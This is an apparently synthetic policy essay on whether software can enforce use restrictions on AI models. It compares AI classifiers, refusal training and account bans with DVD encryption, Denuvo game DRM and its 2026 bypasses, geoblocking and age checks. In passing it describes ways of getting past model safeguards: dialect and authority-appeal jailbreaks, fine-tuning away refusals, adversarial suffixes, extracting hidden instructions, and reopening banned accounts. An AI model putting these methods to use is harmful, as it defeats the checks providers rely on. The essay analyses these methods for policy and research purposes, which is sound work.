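# Can use restrictions on general-purpose AI models be enforced in code?

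## What a use restriction is and where software can enforce it

A use restriction is a rule, in law or in a company's terms, that forbids some uses of a capability and allows others. For example, prescription rules for morphine allow a patient in pain to take the drug but forbid the patient's neighbour from taking it. Over the past few years, legislatures and companies have written many such rules for general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many different tasks that the models' makers did not choose in advance. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, similarly defines such a model as "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" (quoted in Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*).

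A single general-purpose model can write a bedtime story, rank job applicants and find a bug in a program. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that this variety makes the model a poor target for regulation. They argue that harm depends on how someone uses the model, while rules for the model as a whole tend to rely on technical properties, such as its size or the computing power behind it, that don't correspond to any particular harm. They would have lawmakers regulate uses instead. That is sensible, but it shifts the difficulty to enforcement, because the company running the model sees only the text or images that reach its servers and must decide within seconds whether to answer. The question of how far software can make such decisions predates AI. Film studios faced it with DVD players, and central banks with colour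 photocopiers.

Use restrictions also differ in whom they bind. A ban on the user makes an act an offence for whoever commits it, whatever the tool, so fraud committed with a chatbot is still fraud. A duty on the provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market, requires that company to act on other people's conduct. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) reports that China's Interim Measures of July 2023 impose such a duty, requiring providers of generative AI services to act against illegal use by their customers through warnings, limits on functions and suspension of service. EU law also addresses the deployer, the party that uses an AI system under its own authority, and some EU bans, including the AI Act's list of prohibited practices and the ban on intimate deepfakes, apply to more than the individual user.

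A usage policy is a provider's published list of what customers may not do with its models, and it binds them by contract. It can forbid things that are legal, such as erotica. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose these policies but, on Klyman's reading, does not require enforcement. So a restriction on users may exist for years without any provider having a legal reason to build a check for it.

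### What a rule can turn on

A rule may depend on the content the model produces, who is asking, where they are asking from, or their purpose. A program that examines a request has much more evidence of some of these than of others.

Restrictions on content are the easiest to enforce because software can examine the text or image, and they are easier still when someone has already identified the material. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 15,079 child-safety reports for the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a short code computed from a file with a list of codes for known material. Another 2,018 came from a classifier, a program that scores how likely an item is to fall in a forbidden category, and all of these were for material that was not on any list.

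A network address is only a clue to where a user is. Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, an essay on how law applies online, pointed out that nothing necessarily links an address to a person. His main example was age. A child buying pornography in a shop can hardly hide being a child, so an age rule is largely self-enforcing there, but online a child's request looks the same as an adult's. Several of the rules for AI depend on facts about the user that are harder to establish than age. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, forbids searching for vulnerabilities in a computer system without the owner's authorization but permits the same work with it, and authorized and unauthorized users may type identical requests.

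Purpose is the hardest for software to check, because it often depends on what happens later, outside the conversation. OpenAI forbids political campaigning, which its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines as making or distributing campaign messaging at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A paragraph praising a candidate might be for a school exercise or for fifty thousand messages, and the model writes it only once in either case.

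Many rules mix these elements. For example, a ban on intimate images made without consent depends on both the content of the image and whether the person in it consented, which the image alone doesn't show.

### Code as a regulator

The theory behind technical enforcement comes from internet law. Reidenberg (1997), in *Lex Informatica*, argued that the design of networks imposes rules on their users, and that policymakers should recognise and encourage this source of rules alongside statute. Two years later, Lessig published the best-known version of the idea, in which four things constrain behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the physical world as people find it or build it. Online, code is the counterpart of architecture, so a site can restrict entry with a password just as a building can with a locked door.

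Law lets an act happen and threatens punishment afterwards, while code, like a wall, constrains people at the moment they act. Later legal writers made the same distinction in other terms. Cheng (2006) contrasts regulation by "fiat", which bans an act and then punishes it, with regulation by "structure", which shapes what people can do in the first place. Rich (2013), in *Should We Make Crime Impossible?*, examines government mandates to build technology that stops a crime outright, such as a car that detects alcohol in its driver. He calls them "impossibility structures". In a passage quoted in Elon University's notice of the article, he writes that traditional law enforcement tells people they shouldn't do something, whereas these measures make it so that they can't.

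Lessig's more consequential claim was that governments can change the code. He imagined a statute requiring browsers to offer a "kids mode" that would tell every website the user was a minor, and requiring sites to block harmful material when they received the signal. Two companies then made 90 percent of browsers, so the browser requirement would have been easy to impose. The information a software check can use therefore depends partly on how systems are designed and on how few companies control that design. A handful of firms likewise make the strongest AI models that people use over the internet, which is one reason technical enforcement looks attractive for those models.

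Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, accepted that code regulates but thought it misleading to compare code to walls. Software is automatic and immediate, like a wall, but it is also plastic, because programmers can implement almost any rule they can state precisely. He derived four consequences from these traits. Software applies hard rules and cannot apply a standard like "reasonable". The people subject to it may have no way to find out what it forbids. They cannot ignore it the way they can ignore a legal rule that nobody invokes. And it breaks suddenly, because attackers can exploit its plasticity. He concluded that software suits online auctions, whose rules are simple, but is poorly suited to copy protection.

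Modern AI classifiers are a partial exception to one item on that list. A classifier trained on examples can weigh tone and context, so it comes closer to applying a standard than any program Grimmelmann described. But its judgments are estimates and are sometimes wrong. Classifiers also worsen the opacity he complained of, because even the engineers cannot write down where a classifier draws the line.

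Prevention also has drawbacks that punishment lacks. Rich lists the loss of autonomy and privacy, the expense, and the fact that measures meant to make a crime impossible seldom do. He adds that prevention blocks beneficial crimes too, and that public debate about a law dies down once nobody can break it. A driver who speeds to a hospital can explain herself to a judge, but a governor on the engine would keep her from speeding whatever her reason.

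### Where a check can sit

A provider can act at several points, some long before a request arrives. It can filter the model's training data, as OpenAI did when it reduced the amount of erotic text in GPT-4's data, according to Klyman. Refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline certain requests, is more important in practice. Usually, people or other models rate sample answers, and the training makes the model more likely to refuse where the raters preferred a refusal. This doesn't guarantee a refusal, and users can find ways around it. Klyman cites experiments in which researchers got forbidden answers by writing in uncommon dialects or appealing to authority, and others in which they removed the refusals with a little further training through the provider's own interface.

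The remaining checks operate at inference time, when a trained model runs to answer a request, or just before or after it. Standing instructions are text that the provider or deployer places ahead of every conversation, for instance to confine a bank's assistant to banking. They cost almost nothing and can be changed in a minute. However, the model receives them in the same stream of text as the user's words, so a clever user can write conflicting instructions that the model may follow instead.

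Classifiers run as separate programs beside the model. An input classifier scores the request before the model answers. An output classifier scores the answer, sometimes while the model is still writing it, and can cut it off. The output classifier can catch cases the input classifier misses, because a heavily disguised request may still produce an undisguised answer. The provider chooses the score that triggers a block. A lower threshold catches more forbidden requests but also blocks more innocent ones.

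Identity checks, which range from a registered account to proof of age or profession, add evidence from outside the conversation. Under Anthropic's policy, users can apply for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program, which cover fields where the same question can serve defence or attack. Verification establishes who the applicant is, but not what they will do later.

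Last, a provider can review accounts after the fact, when it is too late to withhold the answers. A pattern across hundreds of requests may show a purpose that no single request revealed, and a person can weigh the doubtful cases. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, against 1.45 million in the six months before, according to the January edition of the same page. Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000 of them, about one in ten. Neither the bans nor the appeals measure misuse well. The bans also cover breaches of the company's terms and regional limits, and most banned users never appealed, either because they had no case or because opening a new account was less trouble.

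### Circumvention, overblocking and cost

Restrictions as different as a DVD lock and a chatbot's refusal can be compared by circumvention, overblocking and burden. Circumvention means obtaining the forbidden use despite the technical restriction. It matters how much skill, money and time this takes, and whether one person who succeeds can share the method with everyone else. Overblocking means stopping uses that the law or the policy allows. Burden includes money, delay and lost privacy, and it matters who bears it. A provider pays for computing and reviewers, while its customers can lose privacy because, as Klyman observes, enforcing a usage policy often requires close monitoring of what they write.

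Whether a check overblocks depends on whether it is judged against the law or the developer's policy, because the two differ. Meta's policy for Llama 2 prohibited uses related to operating heavy machinery if they risked injury. Klyman gives the example of a robotics company that plausibly breaks this rule by using the model to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot. A check that enforced the rule perfectly would still block lawful and useful work.

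Even a good check runs into arithmetic. A criminal court judges only the people whom someone has accused, while a check at inference time judges every request, nearly all of them innocent. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of all requests that are in fact forbidden. Let *r* be the share of forbidden requests that the check catches, and *f* the false positive rate, the share of permitted requests that it wrongly blocks. The precision of the check, meaning the share of its blocks that hit a forbidden request, is then

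precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1−b))

Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is forbidden, and its check catches 95 percent of those. These figures are illustrative and describe no actual provider. There are 1,000 forbidden requests a day. The check stops 950 and lets 50 through. How many innocent requests it stops depends on *f*:

| False positive rate | Correct blocks a day | Wrong blocks a day | Precision |
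|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 950 | about 10,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.001% | 950 | about 1,000 | 49% |

More than 99 of every 100 blocks are mistakes, even though the check wrongly blocks only one innocent request in a thousand. Catching the last 50 forbidden requests would hardly change that. Only a lower false positive rate or a higher base rate helps. Checking in stages raises the base rate for the later check. Suppose a first check that uses little compute forwards a small pool of suspicious requests, of which 1 in 100 is forbidden. A second check with the same 95 percent detection rate and 0.1 percent false positive rate then reaches a precision of about 91 percent. This assumes the second check is as accurate on the suspicious pool as on ordinary traffic, which is optimistic because the innocent requests in the pool resemble forbidden ones.

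Whether a check with low precision is worth having depends on the harm it prevents and on what happens to the users it wrongly blocks. In the first row of the table, 99.9 percent of innocent requests still go through, and a wrongly blocked user may spend a minute rephrasing. If the forbidden request concerns a biological weapon, a hundred such delays for each correct block are easily justified. The same check would be indefensible if every block led to a ban or a call to the police. Wrong blocks also affect some users more than others, since a toxicologist may get them every day while someone who asks for recipes will rarely get one.

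### What usage policies forbid

Providers enforced use restrictions in other ways before they adopted automatic checks. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that it did not permit tools for generating tweets and Instagram posts. Developers then needed approval for their applications. OpenAI dropped the wait for approval in October 2022 and the registration requirement in November, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT. It replaced them with automated and manual monitoring.

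Klyman surveyed the policies of 30 developers as they stood in spring 2024, including 12 that let anyone download their main model, and sorted the prohibitions into 127 categories. Anthropic's policy named 69 of these categories, while the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi named six. All 30 developers banned unlawful content in general terms. They agreed less on specifics, with 26 banning misinformation, 26 banning harassment, 21 naming child abuse material and only seven naming weapons. Developers of downloadable models listed 24.5 prohibitions on average, against 20 for the others, although they have few means of enforcing them. Klyman suggests that developers write bans more readily when nobody expects enforcement, though he also points to the standard licences that many developers of downloadable models share.

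Klyman could find little information about enforcement. Of 14 developers that had filed transparency reports with researchers, ten described their enforcement in general terms and eight disclosed whether users could appeal. Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy. Klyman thought some firms might be publishing such policies as public relations.

The policies now in force are more specific, especially about hacking and decisions that affect people's lives. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) added a section on attacks against computers and networks, after the company had released tools that let its models act on a computer by themselves. The policy's current text took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API usage policy* (2026), by the policy tracker ConductAtlas. Its prohibitions on weapons development, malware, election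 disinformation, tracking people without their consent and sexually explicit content apply to everyone. Anthropic generally allows its models to be used for advice or decisions in areas such as medicine, credit, hiring and housing if a qualified person reviews what the model recommends and the individual affected is told that AI was involved. Both conditions concern what people do in a clinic or an office, which a check on the model's text cannot verify.

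OpenAI's policy, effective 20 November 2026, covers many of the same uses, but it bans political campaigning and real-money gambling outright. It prohibits sexual violence and non-consensual intimate content but has no general ban on sexual material for adults. Anthropic, which Klyman counted in 2024 among nine developers that barred political content, now prohibits deception in politics but not campaigning as such. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter. It groups its bans into four categories: illegal or dangerous activity, attacks on security, sexual or hateful or violent content, and deception. Google reserves the right to make exceptions for educational, scientific or artistic work, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm. A human reviewer can apply such exceptions, which is close to what Grimmelmann thought software could not do.

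Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all describe combining automatic detection with later sanctions. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page mentions automated systems, human review, notices to users, account restrictions after repeated violations, and appeals. OpenAI also monitors use, withdraws access and hears appeals. Anthropic may warn users, slow their access or end it. It separates these sanctions from its real-time blocks and tells users that running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation. When violations are rare, even an accurate detector can block many permitted requests.

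Some customers again need approval in advance. OpenAI now requires its own review before anyone uses its models for national security, intelligence or law enforcement, and before any platform resells direct access to them. It can also grant exceptions to selected partners, case by case and on written terms. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions by contract for certain government customers.

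## Copy protection on DVDs and PC games

Digital rights management, or DRM, is software or hardware that limits what a buyer can do with a copy of a work. In one respect its task is easier than that of an AI provider's check, because a copy lock only has to establish that a disc is in an approved machine or that someone has paid for a game, not what the buyer intends. Grimmelmann still singled out copy protection as a job that software does badly, and the history of the DVD supports his view. PC games are a less clear case, because publishers have made money from locks they expected to fail within months.

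### How DVD encryption worked

In the mid-1990s, film studios agreed to release films on DVD once manufacturers had settled on an encryption scheme, the Content Scramble System (CSS). The studios wanted to stop owners from copying the film into an ordinary file, but they also wanted every approved player to show every disc without contacting a server. The disc and the player therefore had to contain everything needed to unlock the film.

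CSS used a chain of keys. Each licensed manufacturer received a secret player key, one of about 400. Each disc had a disc key, and each film on it had a title key. If E(K, X) means "X encrypted with key K", a disc held the following:

- E(player key 1, disc key), E(player key 2, disc key), and so on for every player key
- E(disc key, title key)
- E(title key, film)

A player found the entry that matched its own player key and decrypted it to get the disc key. It used the disc key to get the title key, and the title key to unscramble the film during playback. The keys were in a part of the disc that home recorders could not write, so a person who copied only the scrambled film onto a blank disc made a disc that no player could play. A computer's DVD drive also withheld the keys until the playback program exchanged secret codes with it to show that the program came from a licensed maker.

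Encryption normally protects a message between two people from a third who lacks the key. DVD encryption is meant to stop customers from copying the disc, but they own the players that contain the key. Finding the key is laborious in a sealed player but easier in a program on a PC, where the owner can inspect the program while it runs. In 1999 programmers found the key in a software player made by Xing, which had hidden it poorly. That October Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people who stayed anonymous released DeCSS, a small program that copied a DVD's contents to an unprotected file.

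The designers had planned for a leaked key. New discs could leave out the entry for Xing's key, and Xing's customers would then need an update. But nobody could change the discs already sold, and DeCSS had also exposed the cipher, which the industry had kept secret. CSS keys were 40 bits long, which gives about 1.1 trillion possibilities, few enough for a determined attacker to try even then. Within weeks, the programmer Frank Stevenson found a shortcut that needed no player key and reduced the search for a disc key to about 33 million tries. A home computer could finish that in under a minute.

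Better cryptography would have prevented Stevenson's attack but not the theft of Xing's key. It also would not have stopped one expert's work from serving many users. If an expert spends 500 hours extracting a key and a million people then download the resulting program, the work comes to less than two seconds per user. Copy protection of this kind has to withstand its most skilled customer, because all the others can use whatever that customer publishes.

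### The law behind the lock

The US Congress had expected people to break such locks. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work and, separately, distributing tools for doing so. The statute, as quoted in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), defines circumvention as descrambling or decrypting a work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure "effectively controls access" if its ordinary operation requires "the application of information, or a process or a treatment" to reach the work. A lock can therefore be legally "effective" even if it is easy to break, and the trial court in the DeCSS case rejected the defence that CSS was too weak to qualify.

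Eight studios brought that case in 2000 against the publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, which had posted DeCSS on its website. The court ordered the magazine to take down the program and its links to other copies, and an appeals court upheld the order in 2001. By then the code was on many other sites and printed on T-shirts. A Norwegian court acquitted Johansen in 2003 because he owned the discs he had opened. The law was more useful against companies. US courts stopped 321 Studios in 2004 and RealNetworks in 2009 from selling DVD-copying software. These rulings kept such programs out of ordinary shops, but anyone who searched for one could still find it.

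The EU's counterpart is Article 6 of its 2001 Copyright Directive, which requires member states to prohibit both circumvention and the tools for it. Copyright owners are supposed to give libraries, disabled people and certain other users the means to use works in the ways copyright law allows, and governments must step in where owners don't. That duty originally didn't cover works supplied online on contractual terms. Directives in 2017 and 2019 extended it to those works for people with print disabilities, text-mining research, digital teaching and the preservation of cultural heritage.

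The United States deals with lawful uses through temporary exemptions instead. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, may lift the ban on circumvention for particular classes of works. People asking for an exemption carry the burden of proof, and the U.S. Copyright Office (2024) recommends one only when the preponderance of the evidence shows that the conditions are met. In the ninth round, which ended in October 2024, the Register recommended more than two dozen exemptions and the Librarian adopted them all, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). An exemption covers breaking the lock but not selling a tool for it, so a person with permission to open a file may have no lawful supplier of the tool needed to do so.

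### What Denuvo's delay is worth

Denuvo has been the best-known copy protection for PC games since 2014. It comes from an Austrian company of the same name, now owned by the security firm Irdeto. When a buyer first starts a protected game, the game contacts Denuvo's server for an activation tied to that computer's hardware. As the game runs, code scattered through it keeps checking the hardware. Denuvo also disguises parts of the program to make those checks hard to find and remove.

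Denuvo has the same weakness as CSS because the game still runs on a machine the buyer controls, but it can delay cracking. Crackers needed about a month to defeat the first version, according to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*. A stronger version then held for about a year and a half before release-day cracks became normal in 2017. From 2020 to 2025, apparently only two people were still trying to crack Denuvo, and most protected games stayed uncracked.

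William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, estimated what such delays are worth. His 2024 study covered 86 games protected by Denuvo and released on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that Volckmann used the numbers of user reviews and players in place of sales figures, which Steam does not publish.

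Publishers tend to protect the games they expect to sell best, so comparing protected games with unprotected ones would be misleading. Volckmann instead compared Denuvo games with one another, since some were cracked within days and others lasted for months. TechSpot reports that he found no trait that predicted a quick crack, including popularity, price and genre. If the timing of a crack is unrelated to how well a game would have sold, the revenue of games that stayed uncracked can be used to estimate what the cracked ones would have earned without the crack.

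On that basis, a crack in the first week cost a game about 20 percent of its revenue, and a crack after six weeks about 5 percent. If the protection lasted 12 weeks, the loss was close to zero, because most sales had already happened. Protection that lasted six weeks therefore prevented about three quarters of the loss from a first-week crack. Accounts of the overall effect differ. TechSpot reports that Denuvo protected about 15 percent of average revenue, while Slashdot puts the average loss from a crack at 19 percent.

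The method has several weaknesses. Reviews and player counts track sales only roughly. Crackers choose their targets, and if they favour games whose sales are about to fall anyway, the estimate overstates the losses from piracy. Every game in the sample had Denuvo, so the comparison leaves out people who refused to buy a game because of it. It also measures revenue before the publisher pays Denuvo's fees and the developers who build it in. The estimate is therefore best read as the value of keeping a major game uncracked once it has Denuvo, which is more than the publisher gains by choosing Denuvo. According to heise online's *Games*, Volckmann concluded that publishers could remove Denuvo after 12 weeks with minimal losses, and might gain customers who dislike DRM. Several publishers have done so.

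### The bypasses of 2026

In December 2025 a group called MKDev published a new way around Denuvo. A traditional crack removes the checks from one game's code. The new method leaves the game almost untouched and inserts a hypervisor, a layer of software between Windows and the hardware, that returns false information when Denuvo's code examines the machine. The method can be reused across games, so each one takes much less work. TechSpot reported that pirates had *Resident Evil Requiem* and *Crimson Desert* running within hours of release. By 27 April 2026 a public list of Denuvo games that nobody had cracked or bypassed was empty, though it excluded games that need a server connection anyway, according to Techdirt's *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check In Requirement* (2026).

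Bypasses make players' computers less secure. The first versions required players to switch off nearly all of Windows' low-level defences, including Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the computer. Later versions still require them to turn off a memory protection and, while starting the game, the rule that drivers must carry a trusted signature, as Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected* explains. Players also have to trust software from anonymous pirates with access to everything on the machine. Many used the bypasses anyway, so the risk deterred only the more cautious players.

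Irdeto promised a stronger version. In April the publisher 2K and Denuvo also reportedly added a recurring online check to *NBA 2K25*, *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns*. Each game holds an authorisation that expires after 14 days, after which the game won't load until the player connects to get a new one, according to Video Games Chronicle's *As hackers say they've cracked Denuvo DRM*. A bypass that misreports the computer's hardware cannot produce a valid reply from Denuvo's server. But the code that requests the reply is still on the player's computer, so someone who cracks the game in the traditional way can remove that code.

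A cracker known as voices38 kept releasing such cracks through the summer. In September Denuvo sued voices38 in California over 26 games. Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of them, but section 1201 lets anyone harmed by circumvention bring a claim, as Van der Sar explains in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*. Later that month a group behind the hypervisor bypasses disbanded, and a member cited the legal risk, according to TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026).

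Finding voices38 has been harder. The court let Denuvo demand records from three platforms. Discord had no name, email address or phone number on file. Reddit objected and handed over nothing. Valve, which runs Steam, produced records for seven accounts, but the billing names differed and the data pointed to Germany, Brazil, India, Kazakhstan and the United States. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that Denuvo asked for another 90 days in November, while voices38 released a crack for *Phantom Blade Zero*.

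### Music sales without locks

The major record labels, by contrast, dropped DRM from their music downloads between 2007 and 2009. Each label dropped it from its whole catalogue at once, but the labels did so at different times, which created a natural experiment. Laurina Zhang (2014), in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, used this to compare albums whose label had dropped DRM with albums whose label still used it. Her sample covered 5,864 albums by 634 artists, according to Boing Boing's *Study shows removing DRM increased music sales*.

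Removing DRM raised digital sales by 10 percent, after Zhang allowed for genre, release date and seasonal variation. Sales rose 30 percent for lower-selling albums and 41 percent for older albums with sales below 25,000 copies, but did not rise for the best sellers, according to TorrentFreak's *What Piracy?*, which reports on the working paper. One plausible reason is that sharing helps listeners discover music they would otherwise never hear, while hits are already well known. However, the labels chose when to remove DRM, and songs without it could also play on more devices and sell in more shops, so the 10 percent gain may not come from sharing alone.

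Zhang's result is compatible with Volckmann's. The same albums were also sold on CD, mostly without protection, so pirates already had the music and the lock on downloads mainly inconvenienced paying customers. Before the bypasses, Denuvo often kept a new game off pirate sites during the weeks when the game earned the most. A copy lock seems to be profitable when no unlocked copy exists and delaying piracy has commercial value. The 2026 bypasses removed the first condition for most games protected by Denuvo.

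### Who bears the cost

Publishers pay for Denuvo, but it also causes their customers problems that people who download a fully cracked copy avoid. Denuvo limits the number of activations, and replacing hardware can use one up. Notebookcheck reports that for some people playing *Pragmata* on Linux, each new version of their compatibility software counted as another computer toward a limit of five, followed by a 24-hour lockout. Players have long complained that Denuvo makes games stutter, which the company denies. Recurring online checks cause trouble for anyone who travels or has a poor connection, and if Denuvo's servers close, games that still depend on them will stop working.

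A lock on an e-book can disable the function that reads the text aloud to blind readers. The Copyright Office has recognised this problem since 2003, but advocates have had to seek renewal of the exemption that lets readers bypass the lock in each later round. Advocates have never faced serious doubt that this use is lawful, but the lock still blocks it because the program cannot distinguish a screen reader from a copying tool.

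Libraries are allowed to break the copy protection on discontinued games to preserve them. In 2024 the Copyright Office refused to let them give researchers remote access to those games, so a historian may have to travel to a library to play one.

Researchers who study books or films by computer gained an exemption in 2021, but its conditions show that lawful access can take a lot of work. A university must protect the decrypted works with security measures agreed with the copyright owners, or with those it uses for its own highly confidential data. It may share the works with outsiders only for collaboration or to replicate results. Mark Algee-Hewitt, a literary scholar, told the U.S. Copyright Office that his team was so unsure what "collaboration" covered that it had become "exceptionally cautious" about sharing at all. Publishers complained that universities were secretive, and their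 trade association said that none of the ten institutions it had asked about safeguards had confirmed any. The 2024 rule lets researchers log in to another university's collection for their own projects but not take a copy. It also lets trade associations demand details of the security measures.

### Jailbreaks and section 1201

In the same round, the Copyright Office considered whether section 1201 applies to the safeguards on AI models. A petitioner named Weiss asked for an exemption to study bias in generative AI. Security and academic groups wanted the exemption to cover "trustworthiness" research in general, including attempts to make a model produce output its provider forbids. They argued that researchers avoided such work for fear of losing their accounts and being sued.

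The Register recommended refusal, mostly because she thought the researchers did not need an exemption. She examined three kinds of barrier in hosted services:

- **Accounts.** A login is a classic access control, and hacking past one could violate section 1201. The researchers described something else, namely opening new accounts after a ban. Most district courts have held that using valid credentials isn't circumvention, even when the user has no permission.
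- **Rate limits.** These require users to wait. They don't require anyone to supply information to gain access.
- **Safeguards on content.** She included separate filters, hidden instructions to the model and the training that makes it refuse. None of them requires a key or anything like one, and an almost unlimited variety of prompts passes through them in normal use.

Even if the safeguards were access controls, she wrote, a jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to get a forbidden answer despite them, probably would not circumvent them in the legal sense. The system processes it like any other prompt, and nothing in the record showed that it disabled or bypassed the filter. She thought the closest thing to traditional circumvention was adding a string of seemingly random text to a request, but she doubted that even this qualified. She also doubted that the statute covers retraining a model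 until it stops refusing, partly because harmless retraining can weaken refusals by accident.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the agency that advises on these exemptions, agreed about accounts and rate limits but disagreed about one use of jailbreaks. It argued that tricking a model into revealing its hidden instructions is circumvention, because the researcher gains access to a protected text that the model normally withholds. This is a stronger case than an ordinary jailbreak, because the safeguard at least protects an identifiable work.

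The Librarian adopted the refusal, which takes no position on whether such research should be allowed. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said that it "simply is not within the scope of 1201", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The refusal does not bind courts, and the Register stressed that her evidence was thin. Still, the refusal suggests that providers cannot rely on the law that studios used against DeCSS. They can use their contracts and close accounts, and laws against computer intrusion may apply to cruder attacks.

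The Register's reasoning gave researchers little practical protection, because she found that the real obstacle was the providers' control of their own services. One group left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main tests because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspension. Reid Southen lost his Midjourney account while investigating whether the image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. He opened two more accounts to finish the work and lost those too, along with the fees.

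### From the disc to the server

When a model stays on the provider's server, the user sends requests and receives answers but never holds the model or anything that unlocks it, so the argument about keys in the user's hands does not apply. The provider is also in a stronger position than the publisher of a game with an online check, because the game still works once someone removes the check, while a chat program is useless without the provider's server. The argument does apply to downloadable models, as it does to DVDs.

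A provider that learns of a jailbreak can also block it for every user at once, whereas the studios could not alter discs that people already owned. The provider can then search its records for accounts that used the jailbreak, while the studios could not tell who ran DeCSS at home.

Jailbreaks can be shared much as cracks for DVDs and PC games are. A jailbreak is a piece of text that anyone can paste, so one skilled person's discovery can serve thousands of unskilled users until the provider notices, which may not happen if they keep it private. The provider also loses control of the model's answers once they reach a user's screen, just as a studio loses control of a film once it is decrypted.

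The value of a temporary safeguard depends on the harm. Twelve weeks of protection were enough for a game publisher because sales are concentrated around the launch. Delaying attackers is similarly useful while software makers fix a security hole. Instructions for making a weapon don't become safer after 12 weeks, so delaying access to them helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare a defence.

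Keeping the model on a server doesn't make it easier to judge a user's purpose. CSS could check for a player key, and Denuvo can check for an activation, but a request to a model carries no comparable token showing that it is permitted.

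## Location blocks and online age checks

A website that restricts access by country or age keeps its content on its own server, so visitors cannot remove the restriction by altering software on their own devices. The difficulty is establishing where a stranger is or how old they are. Geoblocking, which means refusing or changing a service according to where the user appears to be, is an old method. AI companies now use it too, either to close a service to whole countries or to limit certain image edits, as xAI did with its chatbot Grok.

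### The French order against Yahoo

In 2000, people in France could bid on Nazi memorabilia on Yahoo's American auction site, although French law bans the sale of such items. The anti-racism league LICRA and the Jewish students' union UEJF sued. On 22 May, a Paris court ordered Yahoo to take all measures necessary to dissuade and prevent access to these auctions and to material supporting Nazism, according to UNODC's *UEJF and LICRA v Yahoo! Inc and Yahoo! France*. Yahoo answered that it could not comply because it could not tell which visitors were French.

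The judge, Jean-Jacques Gomez, asked three experts whether that was true. Antiques Trade Gazette's *It is possible to censor the web, experts tell judge* names them as Ben Laurie from Britain, François Wallon from France and Vinton Cerf from the United States, and says the French press called them founding fathers of the internet. Their main tool was the IP address, which every request to a website carries so that the site knows where to send its reply. Internet registries hand out these addresses in blocks to internet providers, so a database of the blocks shows which provider holds an address and, usually, which country its customers are in.

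Yahoo could have located users correctly about 70 percent of the time by this method, according to PastPaperHero's *Ligue Contre le Racisme et l'Antisémitisme v. Yahoo! Inc*, a summary for law students. The method didn't work with some providers, such as AOL, which gave its French subscribers American IP addresses. The experts thought Yahoo could reach nearly 90 percent if it also asked visitors to declare their nationality or residence. On 20 November the judge confirmed his order and gave Yahoo three months to comply or pay 100,000 francs (about $13,000) a day, the BBC reported.

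The last 20 percentage points depended on people answering honestly. Most visitors had no reason to lie, but collectors who wanted a particular medal did, and they were the people the court wanted to stop. The average success rate across all French users is therefore a poor guide to the rate among the most determined ones.

Yahoo also warned of overblocking. Its lawyer Greg Wrenn said that a filter for the word "Hitler" took down memorial sites for Holocaust survivors (World Socialist Web Site, 2000). In January 2001 Yahoo banned Nazi memorabilia from its auctions, though it denied that the French order was the reason. The ban also applied to Americans, who could lawfully buy these items. Later that year a US court declined to uphold the French order, but an appeals court reversed that decision in 2004 for lack of jurisdiction, according to the case archive of the digital-rights group EFF.

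### What a VPN changes

Address databases have improved since 2000, but anyone can now easily get around them with a virtual private network (VPN). A VPN program encrypts each request and sends it to one of the VPN company's servers, which forwards it to the website and receives the reply. A person in Leeds who picks a server in Amsterdam therefore appears to be in the Netherlands. The database correctly locates the server, which is the only machine the website communicates with.

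A website can refuse connections from addresses known to belong to VPN companies, but those companies can change their addresses, and many lawful users connect through VPNs. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) notes that employees routinely use VPNs to reach their employers' systems.

### The UK's age checks

Since 25 July 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required online platforms that allow pornography, or content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to use "highly effective age assurance" to keep that content from under-18s in the UK. Ticking a box to confirm one's age doesn't count. The regulator, Ofcom, lists seven methods that can qualify, including estimating age from a selfie, matching a face to an identity document, and checking a credit card or a mobile phone account.

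Software that estimates age from a face can be wrong by several years, so Ofcom recommends a "challenge age" above 18, much as British shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age. Anyone the software estimates to be below the challenge age must prove their age in another way. Setting the threshold above 18 stops more children but sends more young adults to a second check.

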